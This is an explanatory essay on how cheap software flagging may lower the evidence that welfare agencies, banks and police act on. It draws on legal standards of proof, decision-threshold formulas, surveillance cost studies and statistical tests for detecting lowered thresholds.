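# How Cheap AI Flagging Can Lower the Standard for Consequential Action

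## What does it mean to lower the bar for action?

Welfare agencies, banks, police forces and armies use software to search large populations for the few people they may want to act against, such as a claimant drawing too much benefit, a customer laundering money or an enemy fighter. Some of this software is AI in the modern sense, and some only compares two databases. In either case the work has three steps. The first is candidate generation, in which the software produces flags, each marking a person, claim or place as a possible case for action. The second is review, in which somebody checks the flag against other evidence. The third is consequential action, a step that seriously affects the flagged person, such as a debt notice, a stopped payment, an arrest or a strike. The worry is that once flags cost almost nothing to produce, organisations start to act on weaker evidence, and that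 this can happen without anyone deciding to lower the standard.

### One claim, followed through

An invented agency pays housing benefit to 100,000 people, 2,000 of whom draw more than the rules allow. The base rate, the share of the screened population who are true cases, is 2%. One recipient, Dana, told the agency that her warehouse job ended in September. Software compares every claim with the wages that employers report to the tax office and gives it a score from 0 to 100. The agency flags claims that score above 70, its score cutoff, and sends them to review. The tax records show a payment to Dana in October, and her claim scores 74, so it goes to review. The tax data don't show that the payment was holiday pay she had earned in August.

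An investigator who calls the employer or asks Dana for the payslip will find this out in an afternoon and close the case. One who has only ten minutes will see a wage record that contradicts a claim form, and may well send her a notice for $900. Dana became a false positive, a flagged case that is not a true case, when the software flagged her, and the review determines whether she receives a notice because of that mistake.

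Suppose the agency's rules require two independent records that agree before it sends a debt notice. That is its evidentiary standard, the strength of evidence the rules demand before action. Its effective standard is the strength of evidence in the weakest cases it acts on. If the agency sends Dana's notice on the wage match alone, the effective standard has dropped to a single match, even though the rules haven't changed. The score cutoff is separate from both standards. Lowering it from 70 to 50 would produce more flags and less reliable ones, but as long as investigators insist on the payslip, nobody receives a notice on less evidence than before.

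"Hit rate" can refer to flags or to notices. If the software catches four in five of the overpaid claims and wrongly flags about 3.5% of the correct ones, it produces roughly 5,000 flags, of which 1,600 are right, so the hit rate of flags is 32%. The hit rate of notices could be far higher if review removes most of the 3,400 wrong flags. Both rates depend on the base rate. In a population in which 10% are overpaid, about 72% of the same software's flags would be right.

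Outside an invented example, it is hard to find out which flags were right. The US Supreme Court's *Florida v. Harris* (2013) concerned an older kind of detector, a drug-sniffing dog. If the dog ignores a car with drugs in it, the officer doesn't search the car and the miss is never recorded. If the dog alerts and the officer finds nothing, the dog may still have smelled residue, or drugs too well hidden to find. The Court therefore put more trust in controlled tests, where the trainers know where the drugs are. A benefit agency's misses also go unrecorded, and some of its false flags will look correct, because Dana might pay a debt she doesn't owe without protest.

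### The standards that rules set

Written standards differ with the action they permit, and for most of them courts avoid giving a number.

- Reasonable suspicion lets US police stop a person briefly. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020) the Supreme Court held that it "falls considerably short" of 51% accuracy.
- Probable cause is what US police need to arrest or search. The Supreme Court describes it as a "fair probability" and declines to quantify it.
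- Balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call preponderance of the evidence, is the usual standard in civil cases and means more likely than not. Criminal conviction requires more, proof beyond reasonable doubt.
- Before a military strike, the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges the states that have joined it to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. It gives no percentage.

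*Probable Cause and Reasonable Suspicion*, an essay in the University of Pennsylvania's law review, starts from the distinction between stopping someone and arresting or searching them. Under *United States v. Sokolow*, reasonable suspicion is a lower standard than probable cause and considerably lower than a preponderance of the evidence.

Some of these standards are low enough that a flag alone can meet them. In *Glover*, a Kansas deputy ran the number plate of a passing pickup truck and learned from a state database that its owner had a revoked licence. The lookup did not involve AI. He stopped the truck without seeing a traffic offence or trying to see who was driving, and eight of nine Justices upheld the stop. Justice Sotomayor, the lone dissenter, thought the ruling reduced the state's burden of proof. Justice Kagan agreed with the majority, but only because Kansas revokes licences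 for serious or repeated driving offences, so the match was some evidence of how the owner behaves. She would have viewed the case differently if the licence had only been suspended, because Kansas also suspends licences for unpaid parking tickets. She added that a low enough hit rate for stops could itself defeat an officer's suspicion.

An organisation that acts on a match alone has not necessarily lowered its standard. Showing that the standard fell requires comparing the evidence behind its least-supported actions before and after flagging became cheap.

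### A chain of four links

The argument is that when flags get cheap, more cases arrive for review but the capacity to check them doesn't grow as fast, so people act on weaker evidence.

Before Dana's agency bought the software, its five investigators each worked 200 days a year and looked into 500 cases a year between them, spending two days on each. Those cases came from tips and caseworkers' hunches. Now the same five people receive 5,000 flags a year, which leaves about an hour and a half for each. The agency could leave 4,500 flags unopened, hire 45 more investigators, or check every case less thoroughly. Only the third option lowers the effective standard. This can happen without anyone explicitly deciding to lower it, as when a manager wants the backlog cleared by June but leaves the written rules unchanged.

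Any of the links can break. The third looks the least secure, because software that produces flags easily might also fetch the payslip easily, and checking would then grow with the caseload. Whether the chain holds is a factual question about each organisation, and the answer could well differ between them.

More decisions and more errors tend to accompany a lower standard, but they can also occur without one. Suppose the agency used to send 200 notices a year, of which 10 were wrong. It hires the 45 investigators, keeps the two days per case, and now sends 1,600 notices, of which 80 are wrong. Eight times as many people receive a false debt, which may be a good reason to object to the whole scheme. But the standard is unchanged, because 95% of notices are still correct and the weakest notice rests on as much evidence as before.

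Suppose instead that the agency sends only 100 notices, all based on the wage match alone, and eight prove wrong. Fewer people suffer an error than before, yet the standard has dropped. Averages can also hide a drop. If the software finds a thousand clear cases and the agency adds fifty with weak evidence, the hit rate of notices may rise while the weakest notices get weaker. The hassle rate, the chance that an innocent person is subjected to the action, is a separate measure that can change independently of the other two. Whether a lower standard is bad depends on how much harm a wrongful notice does compared with a missed overpayment.

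### When expense was the limit

The idea that people are protected from actions that take a lot of work is older than current AI systems and comes largely from American privacy law. Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, argued that lawyers who look only at statutes and court doctrines miss much of what protects privacy. Some barriers are built deliberately, such as a fence that keeps strangers off a piece of land. Others, which Surden calls latent structural constraints, are by-products of the state of technology. Some things are so laborious that hardly anyone does them, so no one bothers to forbid them.

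One of Surden's examples is the paper court file. Court records were open to the public, and they contained social security numbers and financial details. To find one person's details, a searcher had to travel to the records office, ask a clerk for the files and read through what might be thousands of pages. For most purposes, this labour protected people roughly as well as a legal duty on others to leave them alone would have. Then courts put searchable records on the web, which removed that protection. Surden calls such a change a rights-shift. It has much the same effect as repealing a privacy law, except that no legislature votes on it and there may be no public debate until the protection is gone.

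This resembles what happens when the standard applied in practice falls while the written rules stay the same. Surden also grants that such barriers are crude, since they stop harmless and useful searches along with unwanted ones. The expense that once kept investigators from looking into Dana also kept them from looking into most of the 2,000 people who really were drawing too much. Surden proposes that lawmakers decide which part of the old protection was worth having and write a narrower rule to keep it.

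Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated what it costs police to track a suspect by different methods. They started from *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 case in which police had tracked a suspect's car for 28 days with a GPS device. Justice Alito wrote in that case that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks took a large team, which only an unusually important investigation could justify. Alito gave no figures, so Bankston and Soltani calculated some. An FBI agent costs about $50 an hour in pay and benefits. Following a car covertly through a city takes five agents in five cars, which costs $275 an hour including running costs. They made the same calculation for the devices in the leading Supreme Court cases and for location data from phone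 companies.

| Method | Per hour, over one day | Per hour, over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit, five cars | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| Radio beeper, followed by one car | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the car | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the carrier Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

The savings from GPS tracking depend heavily on how long a suspect is tracked. *The Cost of Surveillance*, Soltani's short summary for general readers, describes GPS tracking as 28 times cheaper than assigning officers to follow a suspect, but that ratio is for a single day. Over 28 days, the ratio is about 770.

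Bankston and Soltani drew a rule of thumb from these figures. If a new technique costs a tenth or less of what the old one did, its use violates a reasonable expectation of privacy and the constitutional limits on searches should apply. Beepers cost a bit under half as much as five cars, and in the 1980s the Court let police use them on public roads without calling it a search. GPS costs less than a tenth as much as a beeper, and in *Jones* the Court ruled that using it was a search. The rule fits these cases, but Bankston and Soltani built it to make sense of them, so the fit is weak evidence that judges reason this way. They also concede that a line at ten is somewhat arbitrary. An older objection, from one of the beeper cases, is that police efficiency is not in itself unconstitutional. They reply that efficiency is welcome, but that a radical increase in police power needs new legal limits.

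Both essays are about who gets watched, and neither measures whether police then acted on weaker evidence. It is plausible that they did, because an office that must spend $184,800 to follow one man will want a good reason first, while one that pays $30 can do it on a hunch. The expense would have screened the evidence before any judge saw it. But this is an inference, and we can't tell from prices alone what the police did with the locations once they had them. Bankston and Soltani also leave out the costs of equipment and of reviewing the data, so their $0.04 covers only the collection of an hour of someone's location data.

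### What analysis costs now

Tracking made it cheap to collect information, but reading it and drawing conclusions stayed expensive for longer because that took people. That cost is now falling. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a September article for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard AI test has dropped 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's model o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, matched that score for $0.0004 a question. If screening one benefit claim took as much work as answering one exam question, Dana's agency would have paid $30,000 to screen all its claims at the first price and $40 at the second. Both sums would be larger in practice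 because a real case file is longer than an exam question, but the ratio between them matters more here than the amounts.

The 13-fold figure comes from five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, which Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) describes in detail. Roodman and Bye warn that such tests are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Prices also fall fastest just after AI first reaches a given level of performance, by 66% a quarter, and two years later the fall slows to 32% a quarter. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate, between five- and tenfold a year. The disagreement hardly matters here, because even at fivefold a year, the price of a given piece of analysis falls by Bankston and Soltani's tenfold mark in about a year and a half.

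Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) provide a closer match to candidate generation in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, where they had AI agents work out the real names behind online profiles. An agent received a summary of what someone had posted, with names and handles removed, and then searched the web for the author. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might need hours. At $50 an hour, one hour of human work costs more than ten times as much as the most expensive run. The models mostly picked up on clues that a skilled investigator would also have noticed, but at a much lower price. Lermen and colleagues conclude that the "practical obscurity" of pseudonymous accounts no longer holds, which is the same rights-shift that Surden describes.

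The agent correctly named 226 of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, misnamed 25, and gave no answer for the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were right. All 338 had a public professional profile for the agent to find. Lermen and colleagues point out that when few of the people searched for have a match, most of the names an agent offers are likely to be wrong. Checking the names was also much harder than producing them. When the team tried the agent on 33 interviews with scientists whose identities they did not know in advance, it offered 11 names. The researchers checked these by hand and found that the transcripts contradicted two, but they could not fully verify the other nine.

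## Should cheaper flags change the standard of proof?

When flags get cheaper, investigators receive more cases. A short derivation shows that this alone is not a reason to demand less evidence in any one case.

Suppose an investigator at Dana's agency thinks there is a probability p that a claim is overpaid. If the claim is in fact correct, sending a notice does some harm, C_FP, the cost of a false positive. If the claim really is overpaid, closing the file does some harm too, C_FN, the cost of a false negative. The expected harm of sending the notice is (1 − p) × C_FP, and the expected harm of closing the file is p × C_FN. The agency should send the notice when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

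p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a wrongful notice does nine times as much harm as a missed overpayment, C_FP = 9 and C_FN = 1, and the agency should act only when p is above 0.90. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.50. All the numbers for the agency are illustrative.

The agency has already spent d, the cost of finding the case, whether it sends the notice or closes the file, so d appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. The threshold is 0.90 whether d was two days of an investigator's time or a fraction of a cent. A cheap search may well leave the agency with a lower p, because two days of investigation usually turn up more than a database match does, but this weakens the case without changing the threshold.

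Kaplan proposed a version of this rule for trials in 1968. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give it as P > 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where P is the probability of guilt, Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty person, and Di is the harm of convicting an innocent one. Pauker and Kassirer brought the approach to medicine in 1975, and their paper *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) extended it to deciding whether to run a test first. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates their formula as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the harm of treating one who doesn't. The threshold is lower when B is large relative to H, so a doctor may treat malaria on a fairly low probability but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy, an example from *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds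 in medicine*.

The harms are hard to quantify. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors have not used the model widely because its thresholds often look implausibly far from the ones they apply. The formula is therefore a better guide to which considerations should move a threshold than to exactly where to set it.

### Punishment and deterrence

Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, applies much the same rule to decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a driver or approve a drug. Punishment is different because much of its purpose is to influence people who haven't yet done anything. The prospect of a fine deters some people from cheating, but it also discourages some honest people from doing legitimate things, which Kaplow calls chilling. The best threshold for punishment therefore depends on how many people of each kind would change their behaviour if it moved, and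 not directly on how likely a particular defendant is to be guilty. A debt notice falls between the two kinds of decision, since it recovers money and also warns other claimants.

Cheaper detection is a reason for a stricter standard of proof. An agency can achieve a given amount of deterrence by investigating more people or by penalising people on less evidence. Investigating more people at the same standard penalises guilty and innocent people in roughly the same proportions as before. Lowering the standard adds only cases that used to be too weak, so a larger share of the extra penalties falls on innocent people. A lower standard saves the money that more searching would cost, but this saving shrinks as searching gets cheaper. Kaplow concludes that where more enforcement is relatively cheap, it is better to use a lot of it and keep the evidence threshold strict.

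This is a direct argument against lowering the standard when flags get cheap, but flagging software may not meet two of its conditions. The argument leaves out the cost of processing the extra cases, which is the expensive part for Dana's agency. It also depends on a wider search catching guilty and innocent people in the same ratio as before. Kaplow concedes in a footnote that enforcers may already have started where offenders were most common, in which case guilty people would make up a smaller share of those caught with each extension of the search.

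### Is a high probability enough?

Some philosophers and lawyers doubt that a probability alone, however high, can justify action. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, 1,000 people attend a rodeo but only 499 of them paid. A spectator picked at random is more likely than not to have got in free, which meets the civil standard of proof. Yet it would seem odd for the organisers to win a lawsuit against a spectator on that figure alone.

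A flag can look uncomfortably similar. If 96% of flagged claims are overpaid and the investigator knows nothing else about Dana's, the case against her rests largely on how other people's claims turned out. The nearest real examples are cases in which police find a suspect by searching a DNA database and have almost no other evidence. Some American appeal courts have ruled that such a match is enough to convict. In one case, the judge cited a one in a quintillion chance that the DNA came from someone else. Benefit software is far less reliable than that.

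Nance's reply to the puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, seems the most useful for flagging. Nance argues that the evidence should be reasonably complete, meaning it includes what a conscientious investigation would have found. Dana's payslip could be obtained with a phone call, so a notice sent without it fails this test even if p is above 0.90. Tribe, in *Trial by Mathematics*, objects more broadly that mathematical methods conflict with other important values of the legal process, enough to rule out their general use even if they made trials more accurate. Both arguments are good reasons not to let the formula decide a case by itself, but neither makes the price of the search a reason to accept less evidence.

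### How a sensible organisation can drift

The derivation assumed that the agency counts all the harm it does. In practice, a wrongful $900 notice may cost Dana her rent money and several weeks of worry, while it costs the agency one appeal, if she appeals. Let s be the share of C_FP that the agency bears. If it bears all of C_FN, because missed overpayments come out of its budget, its own threshold is:

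s × C_FP / (s × C_FP + C_FN)

With C_FP = 9, C_FN = 1 and s = 0.1, the agency's threshold is 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47, while society's is still 0.90. The agency needn't be careless or malicious to use the lower threshold, since it is applying the same rule to the losses it bears itself.

The drop comes from the difference between the two shares. Kaplow points out that multiplying both sides of a balance by the same factor doesn't change which way it tips, so an agency that felt only a tenth of both harms would keep its threshold at 0.90. Which harms an agency feels depends on how it rewards its staff. Kaplow thinks enforcers' rewards may depend on factors such as the number of successful prosecutions, the fines they bring in, complaints about abuse and embarrassment over exposed errors. The first two probably lower the threshold and the last two raise it. An office that judges investigators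 by the fraction of cases they win might pursue fewer cases and put more work into each.

An agency with s = 0.1 had a threshold of 0.47 even before flags were cheap. But when every case took two days to investigate, p was probably close to 0 or 1 by the time anyone had to decide, so it hardly mattered which of the two thresholds the agency used. Cheap flags produce many cases in between, such as a bare wage match with p = 0.6, where the agency wants to act and society would prefer that it didn't. If this is right, the conflict of interest already existed, and long investigations used to hide it.

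### What is a check worth?

Suppose a phone call to the employer costs k and would settle Dana's case for certain, and that the notice goes out unless someone makes the call. The call then prevents an expected harm of (1 − p) × C_FP, but the agency bears only (1 − p) × s × C_FP of that harm. It will make the call only if k is below the amount it bears. With p = 0.6 and k = 1, the call is worth 3.6 to society but only 0.36 to the agency, so the agency won't make it even though society would benefit.

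This result depends on the default, because the agency could also close the file. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* deals with the same three-way choice in medicine. A doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test only in between, where the test is worth its risks. For Dana's claim, the three options lead to the following losses (illustrative numbers, with p = 0.6 and k = 1).

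| Option | Expected cost to society | Expected cost to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Close the file | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Check, and send a notice only if the claim is overpaid | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Send the notice unchecked | 3.60 | 0.36 |

Closing the file is best for society. At k = 1, the call costs as much as the overpayment it might recover, so it makes sense only when the file can't be closed, for example because a manager won't accept unresolved flags. The agency prefers to send the notice without checking, which is the worst of the three options for society.

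Cheaper checks would bring the agency's choices closer to what society wants. At p = 0.6, society wants the call made whenever k is below 0.6, but the agency makes it only when k is below 0.36. If k fell to 0.1, the agency would check every case with p between 0.10 and 0.89, while society would want checks between 0.10 and 0.99. Software that fetched the payslip as easily as it produced the flag could therefore close most of the gap, even if the agency's incentives stayed the same. Real checks are imperfect, though, so they would be worth less than these figures assume.

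A check can also burden the person under investigation, even if it clears her. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, includes this burden in a rule for whether to continue a case at an early stage, and finds that no single threshold of evidence suits every case. It can be right to drop a fairly strong case that would take a search of a huge organisation's documents to settle, and to continue a weaker one that a single witness could resolve. The decision should therefore take into account the cost and burden of the next step, but not what the agency has already spent on getting the flag.

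### The same tool on more people

Cheap flagging also makes it tempting to search more people, and the base rate usually falls as the search widens. Suppose a tool flags 90% of true cases (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (its false positive rate). An agency first runs it on 10,000 people it already has some reason to look at, and then on a million people.

| | 10,000 people, 20% base rate | 1,000,000 people, 1% base rate |
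|---|---|---|
| True cases | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Correct flags | 1,800 | 9,000 |
| False positives | 80 | 9,900 |
| Hit rate of flags | about 96% | about 48% |

The software performs equally well in both columns. A true case is 90 times as likely to trigger a flag as an innocent one, so the flag's likelihood ratio is 90. Under Kaplow's rule, the likelihood ratio of the evidence must exceed the prior odds of innocence multiplied by C_FP/C_FN, the ratio of the two harms, to justify acting. In the smaller group, the odds of innocence are 4 to 1, so with C_FP = 9 and C_FN = 1 the likelihood ratio must exceed 36, and the flag alone is enough. In the larger group, the odds are 99 to 1 and the likelihood ratio must exceed 891. The agency would have to find further evidence against each person, independent of the flag and about ten times as likely to turn up in a true case as in an innocent one.

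So a fixed standard of 0.90 requires far more evidence as the search widens. An agency could reasonably act on flags alone in the small group, where the probability was 96%. If it does the same in the large group, it acts on a probability of 48%, even though it hasn't changed the software, the score cutoff or the rules.

The agency with s = 0.1 would still send the notices, because 48% is just above its threshold. If it sends a notice on all 18,900 flags, it feels 8,910 units of harm from the wrongful ones. If it sends none, it loses 9,000 units in missed overpayments, so sending them all leaves it 90 units better off. For society, the same notices do 89,100 units of harm to avoid a loss of 9,000. These totals treat every flag as equally likely to be correct. If the tool gives scores, some flags may be well above 0.90, and the agency could act on those and check or drop the rest.

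### Sixty hours of review

Enough checking would solve much of this. Suppose an office has 60 reviewer-hours a day. If 120 flags arrive, reviewers can spend 30 minutes on each, but if 10,800 arrive, they can spend only 20 seconds. Spending half an hour on each of those 10,800 flags would take 5,400 reviewer-hours a day, or 90 times the office's present staff.

The long queue also raises k, the cost of a check in the earlier inequality, even if wages stay the same. Half an hour on Dana's claim now uses up the time for 89 other flags. A higher k means that fewer checks are worth making. The price of finding cases therefore affects how much anyone knows about a case when deciding it, because it affects the length of the queue, even though it doesn't change the threshold for acting.

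The office could instead raise the score cutoff until only 120 flags are left, but it would then miss some true cases. If it does give every flag 20 seconds, the outcome depends heavily on the default when a reviewer finds nothing in that time. Most flags will lapse if she needs a reason to send a notice, whereas most notices will go out if she needs a reason to stop one. How reviewers actually behave under this sort of pressure is an empirical question.

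### When the action is mild

A respectable argument for acting on weaker evidence rests on how severe the consequence is, not on the price of flags. *On the Degree of Confidence for Adverse Decisions* (Schauer and Zeckhauser, 1996) begins with the trial of a Vermont police officer for misdemeanour sexual harassment. The court let the jury hear only one of five complainants, and the jury acquitted him. His department then reinstated him, as if the acquittal also settled whether he should keep his job. Schauer and Zeckhauser think the department confused two separate questions. In their view, proof beyond a reasonable doubt suits decisions that can send someone to prison, but when the consequence is milder, they would sometimes accept a probability much lower than one half.

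The formula supports them, since a milder action has a smaller C_FP. Suppose Dana's agency pauses one payment for a day while it asks her about the wages, and a wrongful pause does 0.25 units of harm. If pausing an overpaid claim still saves the full unit, the threshold is 0.25/1.25, or 0.20. Even the 48% flags from the million-person search are well above that. A bank uses the same reasoning when it holds a card payment until the customer confirms it by text message.

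But a milder action doesn't lower the threshold if it also achieves proportionately less. Cutting the notice from $900 to $90 might divide both harms by ten, which would leave the threshold at 0.90. The pause is also harder to justify if it protects only one payment. If it saves 0.05 units instead of a full unit, the threshold is 0.83.

Reversibility needs testing too, because a pause may do lasting harm even if the agency restores the payment the next day. Suppose one wrongful pause in ten makes somebody miss the rent, a harm of 9, and the other nine each cause a harm of 0.25. The average harm is then about 1.1 and the threshold is 0.53, so the 48% flags no longer pass. Repeated pauses add to the harm. If Dana gets holiday pay every October, the same quirk in the data could stop her payment every autumn, and if she expects that, she may give up claiming money she is entitled to. Kaplow describes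 this chilling effect, which can happen even if the agency corrects every mistake.

The mild step may also lead straight to a harsher one. Suppose the agency's query becomes a debt if the claimant doesn't answer within two weeks. This is a burden shift, meaning that the flagged person must disprove the flag instead of the organisation having to prove it. If three in ten innocent people miss the deadline, perhaps because they have moved house or can't find the payslip, and each suffers the full harm of 9, the average harm of a wrongful query is about 2.9. The threshold for sending the letter should then be about 0.74, even though the letter only asks a question.

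## How can an outsider tell whether the standard fell?

An auditor who suspects that Dana's agency now acts on weaker evidence can't look up the agency's effective standard, because that standard depends on the weakest cases the agency acted on, and published figures tend to be totals and averages. Four such figures are the most likely to be available, and any of them can change for reasons unrelated to the standard.

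| Figure | If the standard falls | Other reasons for the same change |
|---|---|---|
| Number of notices | Usually rises | The agency hired investigators or screened more people |
| Hit rate of notices | Usually falls | More borderline cases arrived, and the agency treated them as it always had |
| Notices reversed on appeal | May rise | Appealing became easier, or a charity began helping claimants |
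| Minutes per review | Often fall | The software now puts the payslip in the file |

Review time can show that an investigator didn't have time to make a particular check. Nobody can phone an employer and get an answer in 20 seconds, though that may be enough time to read a payslip that the software has already fetched. An average doesn't show how the time was divided between files. Three minutes per file could mean three minutes on each of 200 files, or an hour on ten of them and nothing on the other 190.

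### Hit rate and hassle rate

In *Hassle*, a 2015 Michigan Law Review article, Bambauer imagines a police officer who asks for warrants to search every student room at Harvard because a sound study found drugs in 60% of them. A judge would refuse, even though a probability below 60% is enough for probable cause. Bambauer's reason is that police would search about 2,400 students who have no drugs, while the textbook reason is that the evidence doesn't concern any particular student.

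Bambauer describes a search programme by its hit rate of searches, its hassle rate (here, the share of innocent people searched), the base rate and the miss rate, which is the share of offenders whom the police don't catch. Any three of these determine the fourth. Written out, the relation is:

hassle rate = base rate × (1 − miss rate) × (1 − hit rate) / (hit rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose police in Boston, a city of nearly 640,000 people, have a profile that catches every offender but is wrong two times out of three. The city had 403 murders in 2011, so finding the murderers would mean searching 806 innocent people, a hassle rate of 0.13%. It also had almost 90,000 thefts. With the same one-in-three hit rate, finding the thieves would mean searching about 180,000 innocent people. Bambauer puts the average resident's chance of a fruitless search for theft at 28%, and among innocent residents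 alone it is about 33%. These figures are upper limits because they assume a different culprit for every crime.

Bambauer thinks courts seldom had to consider hassle separately because the methods they approved, such as tips and officers' own observations, took too much work or luck to use on many people. Computers removed that limit. In 2011, the US court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance examined a National Security Agency programme in which only 0.197% of the communications collected were purely domestic, but that was at least 48,000 a year. The court ruled the programme unconstitutional, partly because of this number and partly because the agency had done too little to limit what it collected and kept.

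A high hassle rate doesn't show that the standard fell, and police can reduce hassle without requiring better evidence, for example by responding to a random selection of alerts, as Bambauer suggests for common crimes. In New York, the hassle rate rose and the share of stops leading to an arrest fell. The police department's Street Crime Unit stopped 45,000 people in 1997 and 1998, and 21% of the stops led to an arrest. In 2010 and 2011, New York police made nearly 1.3 million stops, and 6% led to an arrest. These figures suggest a lower standard, but they compare one specialised unit with a whole force, so some of the drop may come from different officers doing different work.

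Better filtering could reduce both harms. If a profile is right more often, police can catch as many offenders while searching fewer innocent people. Bambauer favours data-driven policing partly for this reason, and the cases under "When has cheaper flagging kept or raised the standard?" test this claim.

### Why the average can mislead

Suppose Dana's agency sent 20 notices last year, ten in cases with a 0.9 probability of overpayment and ten in cases with a 0.5 probability. The expected hit rate was 0.70. This year the software finds more borderline cases, and the agency sends ten notices at 0.9 and forty at 0.5. The expected hit rate drops 12 points to (9 + 20)/50, or 0.58, but the effective standard is the same because the weakest case that gets a notice has a probability of 0.5 in both years.

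Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. The marginal cases, which the agency only just acts on, determine the effective standard. The average also includes the stronger cases, so it can change with the mix of strong and marginal cases even when the standard stays fixed.

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give an example with two invented groups of drivers, red and blue. Police search 71% of the red drivers and find contraband, such as drugs or weapons, in 39% of those searches. They search 64% of the blue drivers and find contraband in 44% of those searches. One explanation is that officers search red drivers when the probability of contraband is at least 30%, but require 35% for blue drivers. The same four percentages could also arise if the threshold for blue drivers were only 25% and guilty and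 innocent drivers were easier to tell apart in the blue group. So we can't tell from the rates alone which group the police search on a lower standard of evidence.

It sometimes helps to look at the search rate and the success rate together. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, prove that if police search one group more often and less successfully than another, they are applying a lower standard to it. The proof assumes that the share of people who belong to a given group only rises or only falls as risk increases. Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian police agencies in 2022, and the results pointed to discrimination against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32.

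An auditor could treat the claims before and after the software arrived as the two groups. If the agency screened the same number of people in both years, the test would give a false alarm in the example with 20 and 50 notices, because the agency acted more often and less successfully even though its standard hadn't changed. The condition fails because the software added cases in the middle of the range and none at the top. Cheap flags probably add many such cases, so the test is risky for this purpose. Gaebler and Goel found that the test still works despite the modest violations they saw in data on lending, education and criminal justice. But they warn that it can go wrong when one group is much easier to assess than the other, and new software could easily create such a difference.

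### Estimating the standard itself

Simoiu and colleagues instead try to estimate the standard directly, using a method they call the threshold test. They assume that an officer reduces everything about a stopped driver to one probability, p, that the driver has contraband. The officer searches if p is at least t, and then finds contraband with probability p. The threshold t is the effective standard, and it depends on the driver's race and the police department. A curve describes how p varies among the stopped drivers of each race in each department. The search rate is the share of these drivers whose p is at least t, and the hit rate is the average p among the drivers searched.

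Each race in each department has three unknowns: the curve's mean, its spread and the threshold t. Only two rates are observed, the search rate and the hit rate. With 100 departments and four racial groups, that makes 1,200 unknowns and 800 observed rates. Simoiu and colleagues therefore assume that each curve's mean and spread each combine a race effect with a department effect, which reduces the unknowns to 606. For departments with little data, they also use data from the other departments to inform the estimates. The test then estimates thresholds and curves that fit the observed rates.

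They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina, from 2009 to 2014.

| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate of searches | Inferred threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The hit rates for white and black drivers are only three points apart, but the inferred threshold for black drivers is less than half that for white drivers. In Raleigh, the hit rates would wrongly suggest a higher threshold for black drivers, because searches of them succeeded more often than searches of white drivers (16% against 13%). The inferred threshold was in fact lower for black drivers (6% against 9%). *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) reports a similar pattern in combined data from several states, including North Carolina.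 White and black drivers had the same hit rate, 28%, but the inferred threshold was 20% for white drivers and 16% for black drivers.

Simoiu and colleagues repeated the analysis by year, time of day, age and gender, and the gap remained. They also replaced race with the day of the week, which shouldn't matter much, and found little difference between days. They could not check whether officers suspected more serious offences when they searched black and Hispanic drivers. They add that a search may take fewer resources in a heavily policed neighbourhood, which could justify a lower threshold there. This is consistent with the earlier derivation because, when the officer decides, the resources for the search have yet to be spent, unlike those used to find the case.

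The test would be harder to use on flagging software. One agency's figures from before and after it adopted the software would give only four rates, and there are six unknowns. The simplifying assumption doesn't help enough without at least three groups and five departments, so an auditor would need several offices and at least three periods. The software may also change the curves by changing which cases arrive and how much investigators know about them.

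*The Cross-Context Threshold Test* (Yuan and Ye, 2026) describes a related problem with police stops in New York around sunset. Analysing daylight and darkness separately produced very different risk curves for the same racial group, although nightfall shouldn't suddenly change who carries contraband. Yuan and Ye therefore used one curve for both conditions and required the threshold in darkness to be no higher than in daylight. An auditor couldn't adopt that requirement for the period after the software arrived, because it would assume the drop that the audit is looking for. The threshold test also takes considerable statistical knowledge to carry out, as *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) points out.

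### Missing outcomes

An officer who searches a car usually finds out within minutes whether the suspicion was right. An agency that sends a debt notice may never find out, and it knows even less about the people it didn't flag. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) defines it as having outcomes only for people whom an earlier decision picked out. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have come back for trial.

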